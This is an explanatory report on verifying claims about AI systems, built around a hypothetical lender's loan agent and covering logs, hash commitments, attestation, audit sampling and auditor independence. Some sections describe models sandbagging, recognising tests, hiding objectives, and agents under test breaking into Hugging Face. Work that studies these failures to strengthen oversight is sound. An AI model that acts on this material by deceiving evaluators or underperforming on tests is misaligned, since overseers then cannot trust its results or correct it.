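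This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof that a technical claim is true. Brundage and colleagues thought that few claims about AI development could be established with that much certainty. They grouped the ways of supporting a claim into institutional mechanisms such as outside audits, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as secure chips. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that being able to verify claims would not by itself make developers behave responsibly.

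Many of the claims that developers publish still can't be directly verified or lack good evidence. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 developers, using only the information released alongside them, and found 21 per cent directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran them. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from evaluation reports and model cards (developers' short descriptions of their models). Good evidence supported 38.1 per cent of all claims, but only 26.3 per cent of those about safety. The two studies used different scales, so their percentages aren't comparable, and a claim that scores badly on either may still be true.

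### From a broad assurance to specific claims

Suppose the lender tells a regulator that its agent "operates under strict controls". Nobody can check a claim that vague. The lender has to break it into specific claims, name the evidence that would settle each one, decide who may see that evidence, and preserve it before anyone needs it. Two such claims might be that one approved model version made every proposal (the version claim) and that a person reviewed every freeze (the review claim).

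"Model version" could mean only the trained model, or it could include the instructions, tools and settings around it. The wider meaning is safer. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave 32 invented financial cases to a single AI agent and to a team of ten agents running on the same model. With randomness switched off, each arrangement reached the same decisions whenever Han repeated the test, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A lender could therefore keep the approved model and still change many decisions by rearranging the software around it.

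The word "reviewed" is just as vague. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system at the American health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna could have said that a doctor reviewed every claim. At the lender, an employee who handles 300 proposals in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each. A more specific claim would be that, before each freeze took effect, an employee with authority to reject it opened the customer's repayment history and recorded a decision.

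That wording leaves out whether she thought carefully about the case. The lender could record how long she spent and how often she rejected a proposal, which would give some indication. But it has no record that would settle the matter, and it should not word the claim as if it did.

The next step is to name the evidence for each claim and what would show it to be false. For claims about what a model can do, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly advises policymakers to ask what the developer actually tested and why the result supports the claim. The table shows how the lender might fill in these details for its two claims.

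| | Version claim | Review claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | From January to June, every proposal came from release 4.2 with the approved instructions and settings | Before each freeze, an authorised employee opened the repayment history and recorded a decision |
| Evidence that would settle it | A complete list of proposals, with proof of what software produced each one | A complete list of freezes, the reviewers' activity and decisions, and their permissions at the time |
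| What would refute it | One proposal from other software | One freeze without an earlier decision, or with a decision by someone who could not reject it |
| Who may see it | The regulator and an outside auditor | The regulator and an outside auditor; each customer for her own freeze |
| What to preserve | The model, instructions, settings, inputs and outputs | What the screen showed, who acted, when, and with what permissions |

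Both claims contain the word "every", so a checker needs a complete list. The agent's log may not be complete, since a freeze that bypassed the agent wouldn't appear in it. The checker can compare the log with the lender's account system, which records each freeze for other purposes. If the account system shows 4,100 freezes and the log shows 4,080 approvals, the lender has at least 20 freezes to explain. This comparison doesn't work for proposals that the reviewer rejected, because they never reached the account system.

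The lender should decide who may see the evidence before a dispute arises, because once one has begun, the lender may have reasons to refuse access. The log contains personal data, and the provider may treat the model as a trade secret. Technical schemes do not necessarily keep such information private. For example, *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking how a provider trained a model, offers no privacy for data that the provider has to disclose in a dispute. A lender that used a similar scheme would need separate rules to protect its customers' privacy.

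The lender has to start preserving records before the agent starts running. If it doesn't store the reviewer's permissions on the day she approves a freeze, it may be unable to reconstruct them when a regulator asks six months later. The lender should also state how long a claim holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "validity period" for how long people may rely on an audit's conclusion, which they should revisit when the system changes. The version claim should likewise lapse as soon as the lender changes the model or its instructions.

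### Tools for preserving the evidence

The lender can use action logs, fixed model versions, cryptographic commitments and hardware attestation. They protect against different problems, and none covers both claims.

#### Action logs

An action log records what the software and its users did. Each time the agent proposes a freeze, the lender's system would log the time, the account, the model version and the data the agent used. It would also log when the reviewer opens the case, when she decides, and when the freeze takes effect. A checker can then look for freezes that took effect before the reviewer decided.

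A log is good evidence of a sequence of events if the system that writes it is reliable and nobody has tampered with it. But the lender controls that system and could omit or invent entries. Even a genuine entry, such as "approved by reviewer 12", shows only that someone using that reviewer's login clicked the button.

Electronic signatures can help with the login problem because they tie an entry to a key that only one person should hold, but they don't make the entry true. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) makes this point about reports of software flaws, some of which describe attacks that don't exist. A signature on such a report shows only who submitted it. The reviewer could likewise sign a statement that she had read a repayment history she never opened.

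#### Fixed model versions

To keep the model version fixed, the lender approves one dated release, records its identifier with every proposal, and doesn't switch to another release without a new approval. If the model runs on the lender's own computers, the lender can also keep a copy and run it again later.

Han shows why the copy matters with a simple credit-scoring model that involves no randomness and no AI agents. He trained one version on 5,808 real credit records and an updated version on 7,745, leaving the code and cut-offs unchanged. The two versions ranked applicants by risk almost equally well but made different decisions on 23 of the 1,937 records set aside for testing. In one case, the old version gave an applicant a score of 0.5580, just above the 0.55 cut-off for denial. The new version gave 0.5488, so the applicant would have got a referral instead.

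Han used the old version to reproduce the denial exactly and to test the stated reasons by changing one input at a time. A lender that had kept only the new version could not reproduce the denial. It could explain why the new version would refer the applicant, but she would want to know why the old one turned her down.

A lender that reaches the model over the internet usually can't keep a copy, because the provider holds it. Han ran his 32 invented cases on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual decision as the first in every case, but agreement then fell to 90.6 per cent. He also fixed a hosted model to one dated release with the tightest settings available, and it still departed from its usual answer in one of 320 runs. One deviation can't establish an error rate, as Han says, but it shows that a fixed version doesn't guarantee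 identical results.

A version number is also only as reliable as whoever reports it. Public model hubs attach version numbers and model cards to the models they host, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes another risk, that an auditor correctly certifies one model while a different one is in use. This could happen at the lender without dishonesty, for example if an engineer connected the wrong server.

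#### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment lets the lender fix a record now and reveal it later. It works in four steps.

1. At the end of the day, the lender saves the log as a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly produce a second file with the same hash.
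3. The lender publishes the hash somewhere it can't later change it, for example by sending it to the regulator, and keeps the file private.
4. If a dispute arises, the lender reveals the file. The checker computes its hash and compares it with the published one.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, someone who suspected that a short file contained either "approved" or "rejected" could hash both words and see which hash matched.

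The lender may also want to reveal one customer's entry without exposing the rest. It can do this with a Merkle tree, the kind of commitment that *OVIG* uses. The lender hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it publishes. A customer could then check her entry in a day's log of 300 by recomputing the published hash from that entry and about nine other hashes.

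If the hashes match, the record existed by the time the lender published the hash and nobody has altered it since. This is useful because the lender has to commit before it knows which freezes will lead to complaints. In its teaching slides, HAIC (2026) applies the same idea to AI development, where a developer could commit to its training data and settings and reveal them later.

But a matching hash doesn't show that the record is true. If the lender's software wrote "release 4.2" next to a proposal that came from release 4.3, the false entry would still match its hash. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) includes experiments with dishonest recorders who commit to an output they never produced. Comparing hashes cannot expose them, so a checker has to rerun the work or find other evidence.

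The hash also doesn't show that the record is complete. The lender could delete the entries for ten embarrassing freezes at noon and publish a valid hash of the remaining entries at midnight. Publishing a hash every few minutes would leave less time for such deletions, and comparing the log with the account system might reveal the missing entries. The lender could also lose or withhold the file, which nobody can recover from the hash. *OVIG* therefore has to assume that the provider keeps its evidence available.

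#### Hardware attestation

Attestation provides evidence of what software a computer is running. It uses a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read or change. When the lender loads the agent into this area, the processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A checker uses the manufacturer's public key to confirm the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the system also signs each proposal from inside the protected area, the checker can link the proposal to that version.

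Attestation is much stronger evidence of which version ran than a log entry, because the lender's staff can't simply type in a different version number. But it doesn't show that the approved version works well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that, in a system that scores research proposals, a model that was poorly trained or had learned biases from its training data would pass the check every time, as would a flawed scoring guide. The lender's agent could therefore pass every time and still treat women worse.

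The checker also has to trust that the manufacturer protects its keys and has left no hidden flaws in the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns that a state with detailed knowledge of the processor might be able to forge the evidence. Forgery by a state is probably not the lender's main worry, but it would matter if governments used attestation to check each other's AI projects.

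According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current versions of this technology are also typically not practical for the most powerful models, because their parameters take up several terabytes of memory. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the need to trust a chip, because they prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. But producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model.

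Attestation also covers only what passes through the protected area. If an employee could freeze an account by hand, attestation would provide no evidence about that freeze. The lender can largely close this gap by setting its account system to block any freeze unless it has both an attested proposal and an earlier signed approval. The version claim would then have strong support for every proposal that led to a freeze. The review claim would have weaker support, because the lender would know that an authorised person approved each freeze but not how carefully she reviewed it.

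### What a log must contain to support a finding

Even a true and complete log can lack the information needed to answer a legal question. Suppose the lender's log shows that the agent proposed a freeze at 09:14:02, a reviewer approved it at 09:14:05, and the freeze took effect at once. A court couldn't determine from this log alone whether a person could have intervened, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer had the power to reject the freeze or whether the screen let her do so.

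Janssen (2026) proposes a test for this problem in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. A log is enough to answer a question only if some procedure can derive the answer from its contents. Janssen argues that the log must meet two conditions for such a procedure to exist.

- **Typing.** The log must link events to the categories that the law uses. For example, it must identify a file as protected personal data and an address as outside the company.
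- **Relation.** The log must show the connection on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of information came from another, or whether someone's authority was valid at that moment.

The log would have to show that the freeze was an adverse decision about a customer and that the reviewer was the person assigned to oversee it. It would also have to show that she had authority to reject it at 09:14 and how much time she had before it took effect.

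In another of Janssen's examples, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a company deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. It would be a violation if information from the documents reached the traders, but a list of permitted actions wouldn't show whether that had happened.

Janssen's test applies only to yes-or-no questions about particular events. It doesn't cover fairness, which depends on a pattern across many decisions, so it wouldn't help with the lender's bias against women. The test is also only a minimum requirement, because a log could contain all the right categories and connections and still be false.

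The criterion may sound obvious, because nobody can learn a fact from records that don't contain it. Janssen acknowledges that it would be trivial if companies' logs already contained what it requires. He plans to give expert panels the same cases with different kinds of log and see which questions they can answer, but he has not reported any results. Facts missing from the log might be recorded elsewhere, such as in a staff rota or a list of permissions, so it makes more sense to apply the test to all the evidence the lender has kept than to the log alone.

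Still, it is a useful check on legal compliance. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Janssen notes that the article doesn't, on its face, require the categories and connections he describes. A lender could satisfy the logging rule and still be unable to tell from its logs whether the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

### The verifiability gap

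Han goes beyond single questions and asks how much authority a company should give an AI agent in view of the evidence it keeps. He calls the shortfall the "verifiability gap" and defines it for each decision as

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available).

An agent with more authority requires more evidence. One that only summarises a loan file needs less than one that can deny the loan, even if both use the same model. The amount of evidence available depends on whether the company can faithfully explain the decision and reproduce the process that led to it, who is checking, and how much time has passed since the decision. The standard of evidence that applies affects both the amount required and the amount available.

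Han also expresses the gap in units of information. If eight different processes were equally likely to have led to the same freeze, the lender would need at least three bits of stored information to tell which one did, since three bits can distinguish eight possibilities. Meeting this minimum isn't always enough, because the lender could store gigabytes of irrelevant data and still be unable to identify the process.

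A company can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping better records of how each decision came about, or preserving the exact software and data so that someone can rerun the process. If the provider won't release the model, Han recommends delegating less or using a model the company can run itself.

#### Two untested propositions

Han derives several propositions from this idea. One is that companies will stop giving increasingly capable agents more authority once the companies lack the evidence to justify it. Han calls this limit the "authority ceiling". Another is that companies give up speed, flexibility and scope to keep good evidence, which Han calls the "verifiability tax".

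Neither has been tested. Han's four studies deal with the technical causes of lost evidence, such as model updates, and he leaves the behaviour of companies to future research. To test the ceiling, he suggests studying whether the committees that approve a bank's models grant more authority as the models improve, even when the evidence stays the same.

The ceiling may not hold as a prediction, because a lender under pressure from competitors may give its agent more authority than it can justify, at least until a regulator objects. Han could still be right that the lender shouldn't do so. The tax is more plausible, since storing records and keeping old models running costs money, but nobody has shown whether the cost is large enough to matter.

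#### Whether decisions need to be reproducible

Han's emphasis on reproducing decisions may also seem too strict. Banks have long relied on human loan officers' decisions, which nobody can rerun, supported by notes and testimony. If the lender can show what data the agent used and why the freeze was justified, it isn't clear why the customer should need an exact replay.

The best reply is that the loan officer can be questioned about what she did, whereas an updated model may give a plausible explanation unrelated to the old decision. Reproducing the decision lets people test that explanation. This is a good reason to preserve old models where possible, but it doesn't make reproducibility a goal in itself.

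Han ran a small language model on 32 real credit applications with randomness switched off. It produced identical records every time, so a company that measured only reproducibility would have given it a perfect score. But the language model also approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit-scoring model had denied.

### How checkable claims can mislead

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper presented at the FAccT conference, that technical verification can undermine accountability. They focus on cryptographic and statistical methods for checking claims about a system when outsiders have limited access to it. To design these methods, researchers have to turn messy governance problems into problems that a computer can solve. Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions researchers make in doing so contain systematic fallacies, which dishonest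 developers can exploit while everyone else trusts the result.

In the lending case, for example, the lender could prove that the approved model made every proposal, then put a "verified AI" badge on its website. Customers might reasonably take the badge to mean that the freezes were fair. The proof would be sound, but the lender would have chosen a claim it could prove instead of the one its customers cared about.

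Some protocols let an auditor measure a model's accuracy or fairness without seeing its internals or training data, which makes them attractive to banks and hospitals. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind this kind of certification. For example, a lender might pass a fairness test on customer records that it had carefully selected. Even if the mathematics were correct, the result would not show that the model treats the lender's customers fairly in general.

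This is a serious objection to treating a technical proof as a complete answer to a governance question. It is much weaker when the proof answers the question someone asked. If a regulator suspects that the lender secretly replaced its model, attestation is good evidence on that point, and it doesn't matter that attestation can't establish fairness. Without any way to check, the regulator would have to take the lender's word, which may be worse.

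Paris and colleagues want researchers to keep working on verification, developing technical and non-technical methods together with help from other disciplines. For the lender, this could mean combining attestation with interviews of reviewers and an inspection of their workplace. It would also help to list the assumptions behind each proof and ask who would benefit from breaking them. *OVIG* already lists its assumptions, including that most members of the committee checking the evidence are honest. But such a list is more useful to a regulator with technical staff than to a customer who sees only the badge.

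#### Reshaping work for the auditor

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing changes the organisation being audited. Auditors need something they can audit, so organisations create records, measures and internal controls for them. Auditors may then spend their time examining these controls instead of the work itself.

Power described two ways this can go wrong. In "decoupling", an organisation produces paperwork for the auditors while its real work continues much as before. In "colonisation", people reshape their work around the demands of the audit.

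Either could happen at the lender. Suppose an auditor checks that reviewers keep each case open for at least 30 seconds. Reviewers could open a case, look at something else for half a minute and click "approve", which would be decoupling. If they also had to write a justification for every decision, they might have less time to read repayment histories. They might also stop phoning customers to ask about missed payments, because a conversation is harder to audit than a completed form. This would be colonisation, and it could make the lender's decisions worse even as its records improved.

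Power drew mainly on the spread of auditing in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, so his book can't show how common these problems are with AI. Han similarly argues that collecting more AI records doesn't help explain a decision unless they faithfully reflect how the system reached it. Janssen predicts that companies will gain less and less from larger logs if they don't add the missing categories and connections, but he hasn't tested this either.

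These problems are a reason to rely, where possible, on records that the work produces anyway, such as the times when the account system froze and unfroze accounts, but not to keep fewer records of what the agent did. Records like these require nothing extra from reviewers and are harder to improve without changing the work itself. The lender should also be careful about turning a measure such as review time into a target, because staff would then have a reason to meet it whether or not they had reviewed the case properly.

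## Checking the claims and choosing who checks them

The lender now has specific claims about its loan-servicing agent and records relevant to them, but nobody has yet checked the claims against the records. The reliability of a finding depends partly on the checker's method and how many cases she examines. It also depends on her independence from the lender, because a customer has little reason to trust a clean report from someone who hopes for the lender's next contract.

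### Matching the method to the claim

A checker can inspect records, test how the system behaves, examine the inside of the model, or visit the places where people build and use it.

Records are best for checking claims about the past, such as the lender's claim that someone recorded a decision before every freeze. Testing the agent wouldn't help an auditor here, because the claim is about what the lender's staff did.

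Behavioural tests are best for claims about how a system responds to particular inputs. The auditor could give the agent pairs of invented accounts that differ only in the customer's name and count how often its proposal changes. She would learn whether the agent treats women worse now, but not how it treated any past customer.

Researchers often look inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while it works. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite experiments in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Most flags can still be wrong if deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe would flag up to 99 of them but also about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one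 flag in eleven would be right. The probe is therefore useful for choosing which responses to read, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a response is deceptive.

What a model represents internally can also differ from what it does. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and finding it in its output. An auditor who looked only at the internals would have thought the model much safer than it was.

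Visits are best for checking claims about people, premises and equipment. An auditor who sits beside the lender's reviewer for a morning can see what her screen shows and whether the "reject" button works. The reviewer will probably be more careful than usual while being watched, so the visit is weaker evidence of how she normally works, but she may mention a problem that nobody thought to log.

### Checking a sample of records

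An auditor often can't read every record, so she has to decide how many to read. Suppose 1 per cent of the lender's records are false and she draws 100 at random. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 100 are genuine is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. She therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

In general, if a share p of the records is false, a sample of n records will include at least one false record with probability

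1 − (1 − p)^n.

She needs 299 records to have a 95 per cent chance when p is 1 per cent. The total number of records makes little difference. She would need about 290 if the lender froze 4,100 accounts and 299 if it froze a million.

If a checker finds nothing wrong in a sample of 299 records, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all the records are false. If the share were 1 per cent or more, she would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of drawing a sample with no false records. Some of the records she didn't check may still be false.

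This limit matters because both of the lender's claims contain the word "every". If exactly one of the 4,100 freezes lacked an earlier decision, a sample of 299 would include it only about 7 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 3,895 freezes. The auditor would do better to check all 4,100 by computer, which takes seconds, and save sampling for questions that need a person, such as whether the reviewer's written reason fits the repayment history.

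The calculation rests on three assumptions.

- The auditor draws the sample at random. If the lender chooses which records she sees, the numbers mean nothing.
- The list is complete, since she can't draw a record that someone has deleted.
- She recognises a false record when she reads it. If she would miss half of them, her chance of catching one with 299 records falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and she needs 598 to get it back.

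### What a clean set of tests shows

The same arithmetic applies to testing. Suppose an agent passes all 3,000 independent tests, and the tester wants to know how high its real failure rate could be. If the rate were p, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be (1 − p)^3000. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. When every test passes, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

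A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. At the lender, where the agent makes 300 proposals a day, it would mean a failure every three or four days. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show this. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If she wrote ten versions of each of 300 situations, and the agent always treats the ten versions alike, she has effectively run only 300 tests. The limit then rises to about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

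Tests must resemble real use. An agent that passes 3,000 tests on ordinary accounts may still fail on joint accounts if the tester forgot to include them. The problem is worse if some users are trying to make the system fail, because they will look for inputs that cause failures and use them repeatedly. The result holds only for the version tested and for failures the tester would have noticed.

#### Models that behave differently when tested

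The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model may not, because it can pick up clues that it is being tested.

Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the test transcript as more likely to be a test. Konrad and colleagues also cite work in which researchers prompted or trained models to "sandbag", meaning to do badly on purpose, in tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally elsewhere.

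Together, the two results show that a model could recognise a test and act on it, which would invalidate the calculation, though neither shows that models in ordinary use do this. Suppose a model recognised 2,400 of the 3,000 tests and passed those only because it recognised them. Only the other 600 would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 0.5 per cent, even if those 600 were typical of real use. The tester couldn't make this correction, because she wouldn't know which tests the model had recognised. If it recognised all of them, her results would give no limit, and running another 3,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help. She would do better to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use and to keep checking the system after release.

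### Claims that behavioural tests cannot settle

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu apply this problem to regulation. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence of properties that behavioural tests can't establish, however good the tests are.

They distinguish decomposable claims from absence claims. A tester can break a decomposable claim into measurable parts, such as the claim that an agent's error rates for men and women stay within a stated limit. Behavioural tests are often enough for these. They are not enough for absence claims, such as that a model has no secret objective or will not deceive its operators, because a model that hides the property during tests produces the same results as one that never had it.

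Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one. One successful test shows that a model can find a flaw in a bank's software. To show that it can't, a tester would have to rule out that it was deliberately underperforming or would succeed with better prompts or tools.

Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, but it becomes a problem when a regulator treats it as settled.

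#### How they rate existing rules

Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and company frameworks, on whether independent verifiers could check the relevant claims with the access they usually get.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Verifiers can routinely check the claims | 0 | |
| Green and amber | They can routinely check some of the claims | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme |
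| Amber | They can check the claims partly, or with special access under agreed conditions | 16 | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | The claims need access that verifiers don't have at scale | 3 | Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the AI Act; California's SB 53; California's vetoed SB 1047 |
| None | | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

These are the numbers in their full table. Their text speaks of four red ratings, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice.

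The ratings deserve some caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts and relied on summaries for the rest. They also rated SB 53 red and Article 55 amber, although by their own account both accept behavioural tests and documents as evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu gave SB 53 a red rating because they think its reports make sense only if developers can establish, for example, that a model has no hidden objectives. But the law mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A regulator can check whether a developer did this without knowing whether the model has a hidden objective. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

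The counts are therefore a poor guide to how well particular laws work. The argument about absence claims is sound and doesn't depend on the counts.

#### Whether a good process is enough

One reply is that other regulated fields manage without such proof. Nobody can show that an aircraft will never crash. Regulators instead look at how the manufacturer designed and tested it, and the manufacturer uses the results to argue that the risk is acceptably low. They treat medical devices similarly.

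Seth and Sankarapu answer that these fields understand their failures comparatively well, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. An engineer knows roughly what loads a wing will meet, and the wing performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Nobody can yet describe the operating conditions of a general-purpose AI model in this way.

Konrad and colleagues also argue for relying on process, but their argument doesn't depend on AI resembling an aircraft. They compare an AI system to a surgeon. A hospital lets her operate without a theory of how her brain works, relying instead on her training, exams and supervised practice, and on the power to withdraw her licence if her patients do badly. They propose authorising AI systems in the same way, for one specific use at a time. Each use would need independent checks, continued monitoring,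 a named party who is accountable, a way for people to appeal, and a way to withdraw permission. Strength in one of these couldn't make up for the lack of another.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Konrad and colleagues explain how a regulator could reasonably permit a use of a model without knowing everything about it. Seth and Sankarapu object to claiming knowledge that nobody has. A regulator could therefore let the lender use its agent while stating that no one has shown the model to be free of hidden objectives.

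This works best when people notice failures quickly and can repair them. If the agent starts freezing the wrong accounts, the lender can unfreeze them and suspend the agent. Withdrawing permission doesn't help much after a model has helped someone release a pathogen. The surgeon comparison also leaves out scale. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, while a flaw in a popular model can affect thousands of organisations on the same day.

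Regulators also don't always do the monitoring that the reply relies on. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 9 per cent of the documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

#### Adding evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu suggest that developers and outside evaluators try combining behavioural tests with three kinds of internal evidence. The first comes from a linear probe. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the model's internal computation and see how its behaviour changes. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training to see whether the relevant internal feature came from that training.

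An outside verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over the model. Someone independent of the developer would set minimum standards in advance, and the verifier would publish the result whether or not the developer's findings held up. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks isn't yet feasible for models above about 400 billion.

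They concede that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific, but they hope that three methods will be harder to fool than one. A bigger limitation is that the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can test on a fixed set of examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A successful pilot would give better evidence about refusals, but it wouldn't establish that a model has no hidden objective.

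### Checking someone else's system

When a lender checks its own agent, it mainly has to guard against mistakes. Its staff can open every file, and they gain nothing by fooling themselves. A regulator checking the same agent must also consider whether the lender has arranged the evidence. She sees the records the lender gives her and speaks to the people it puts forward, so the same test result may convince the lender but not her.

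The lender's own checks are still worth doing because they are the quickest way to find and fix problems, but they do little to persuade people who doubt the lender's honesty. This difficulty is greatest between rival governments, where each side may expect the other to cheat and neither wants to reveal its secrets.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses these differences to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit could conclude with confidence that a company is careless.

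- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and has them rely less on the company's word. They also look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
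- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects, but the paper judges that it isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. This isn't feasible yet either.

If the paper is right about feasibility, no outside audit can currently rule out serious deception by a leading AI company, and any company or politician who says one can is overstating what audits can do.

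Audits at higher levels are both harder to deceive and broader in scope, but a regulator may want one without the other. Someone who only wants to know whether the lender secretly changed its model needs evidence that is hard to fake, but doesn't need a review of the whole company. Audit reports would be more useful if they stated scope and resistance to deception separately.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives a good reason for the broad scope: auditors can reach the wrong conclusion if they examine one part of an organisation as if it were the whole. For example, a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, and a test of the public product would miss this. The paper proposes that auditors examine hardware and management as well as software, and carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

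### Choosing the verifier

#### Who pays

Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The best-known example of this problem is credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. Many top-rated securities later collapsed. Critics of private AI auditing fear that AI companies will shop for favorable auditors in the same way.

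In its original form, SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have had a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. That would have made a certificate worth a lot of money and given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

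The usual reply is that the government would supervise the certifiers, which helps but isn't enough by itself. SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation, but American regulators had already officially recognized the big rating agencies before 2008. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help people identify an auditor and see whether others have complained, but the company could still choose and pay the auditor.

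*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes going further by requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around. A new body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects accounting firms in the United States. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. This last point is the most important because the other measures restrain auditors but leave them dependent on the company's money. A regulator could, for instance, collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

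Government bodies can check a company's claims without depending on its fees, but they may lack the power to act on what they find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Almost every evaluation body in these jurisdictions lacked the power to act on its findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding rule requiring model developers to undergo evaluation.

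#### Whether the verifier has enough skill and time

An independent auditor may still lack the expertise to find the problem. An accountant, for example, may know how to sample records but not how a language model guesses a customer's sex. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation has all the expertise needed.

Time can be just as scarce. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers.

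Their report still revealed a great deal about the attack, so a short investigation can be worthwhile. But if investigators find no evidence of a problem after six days of this kind of work, that is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

#### What the verifier may see

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

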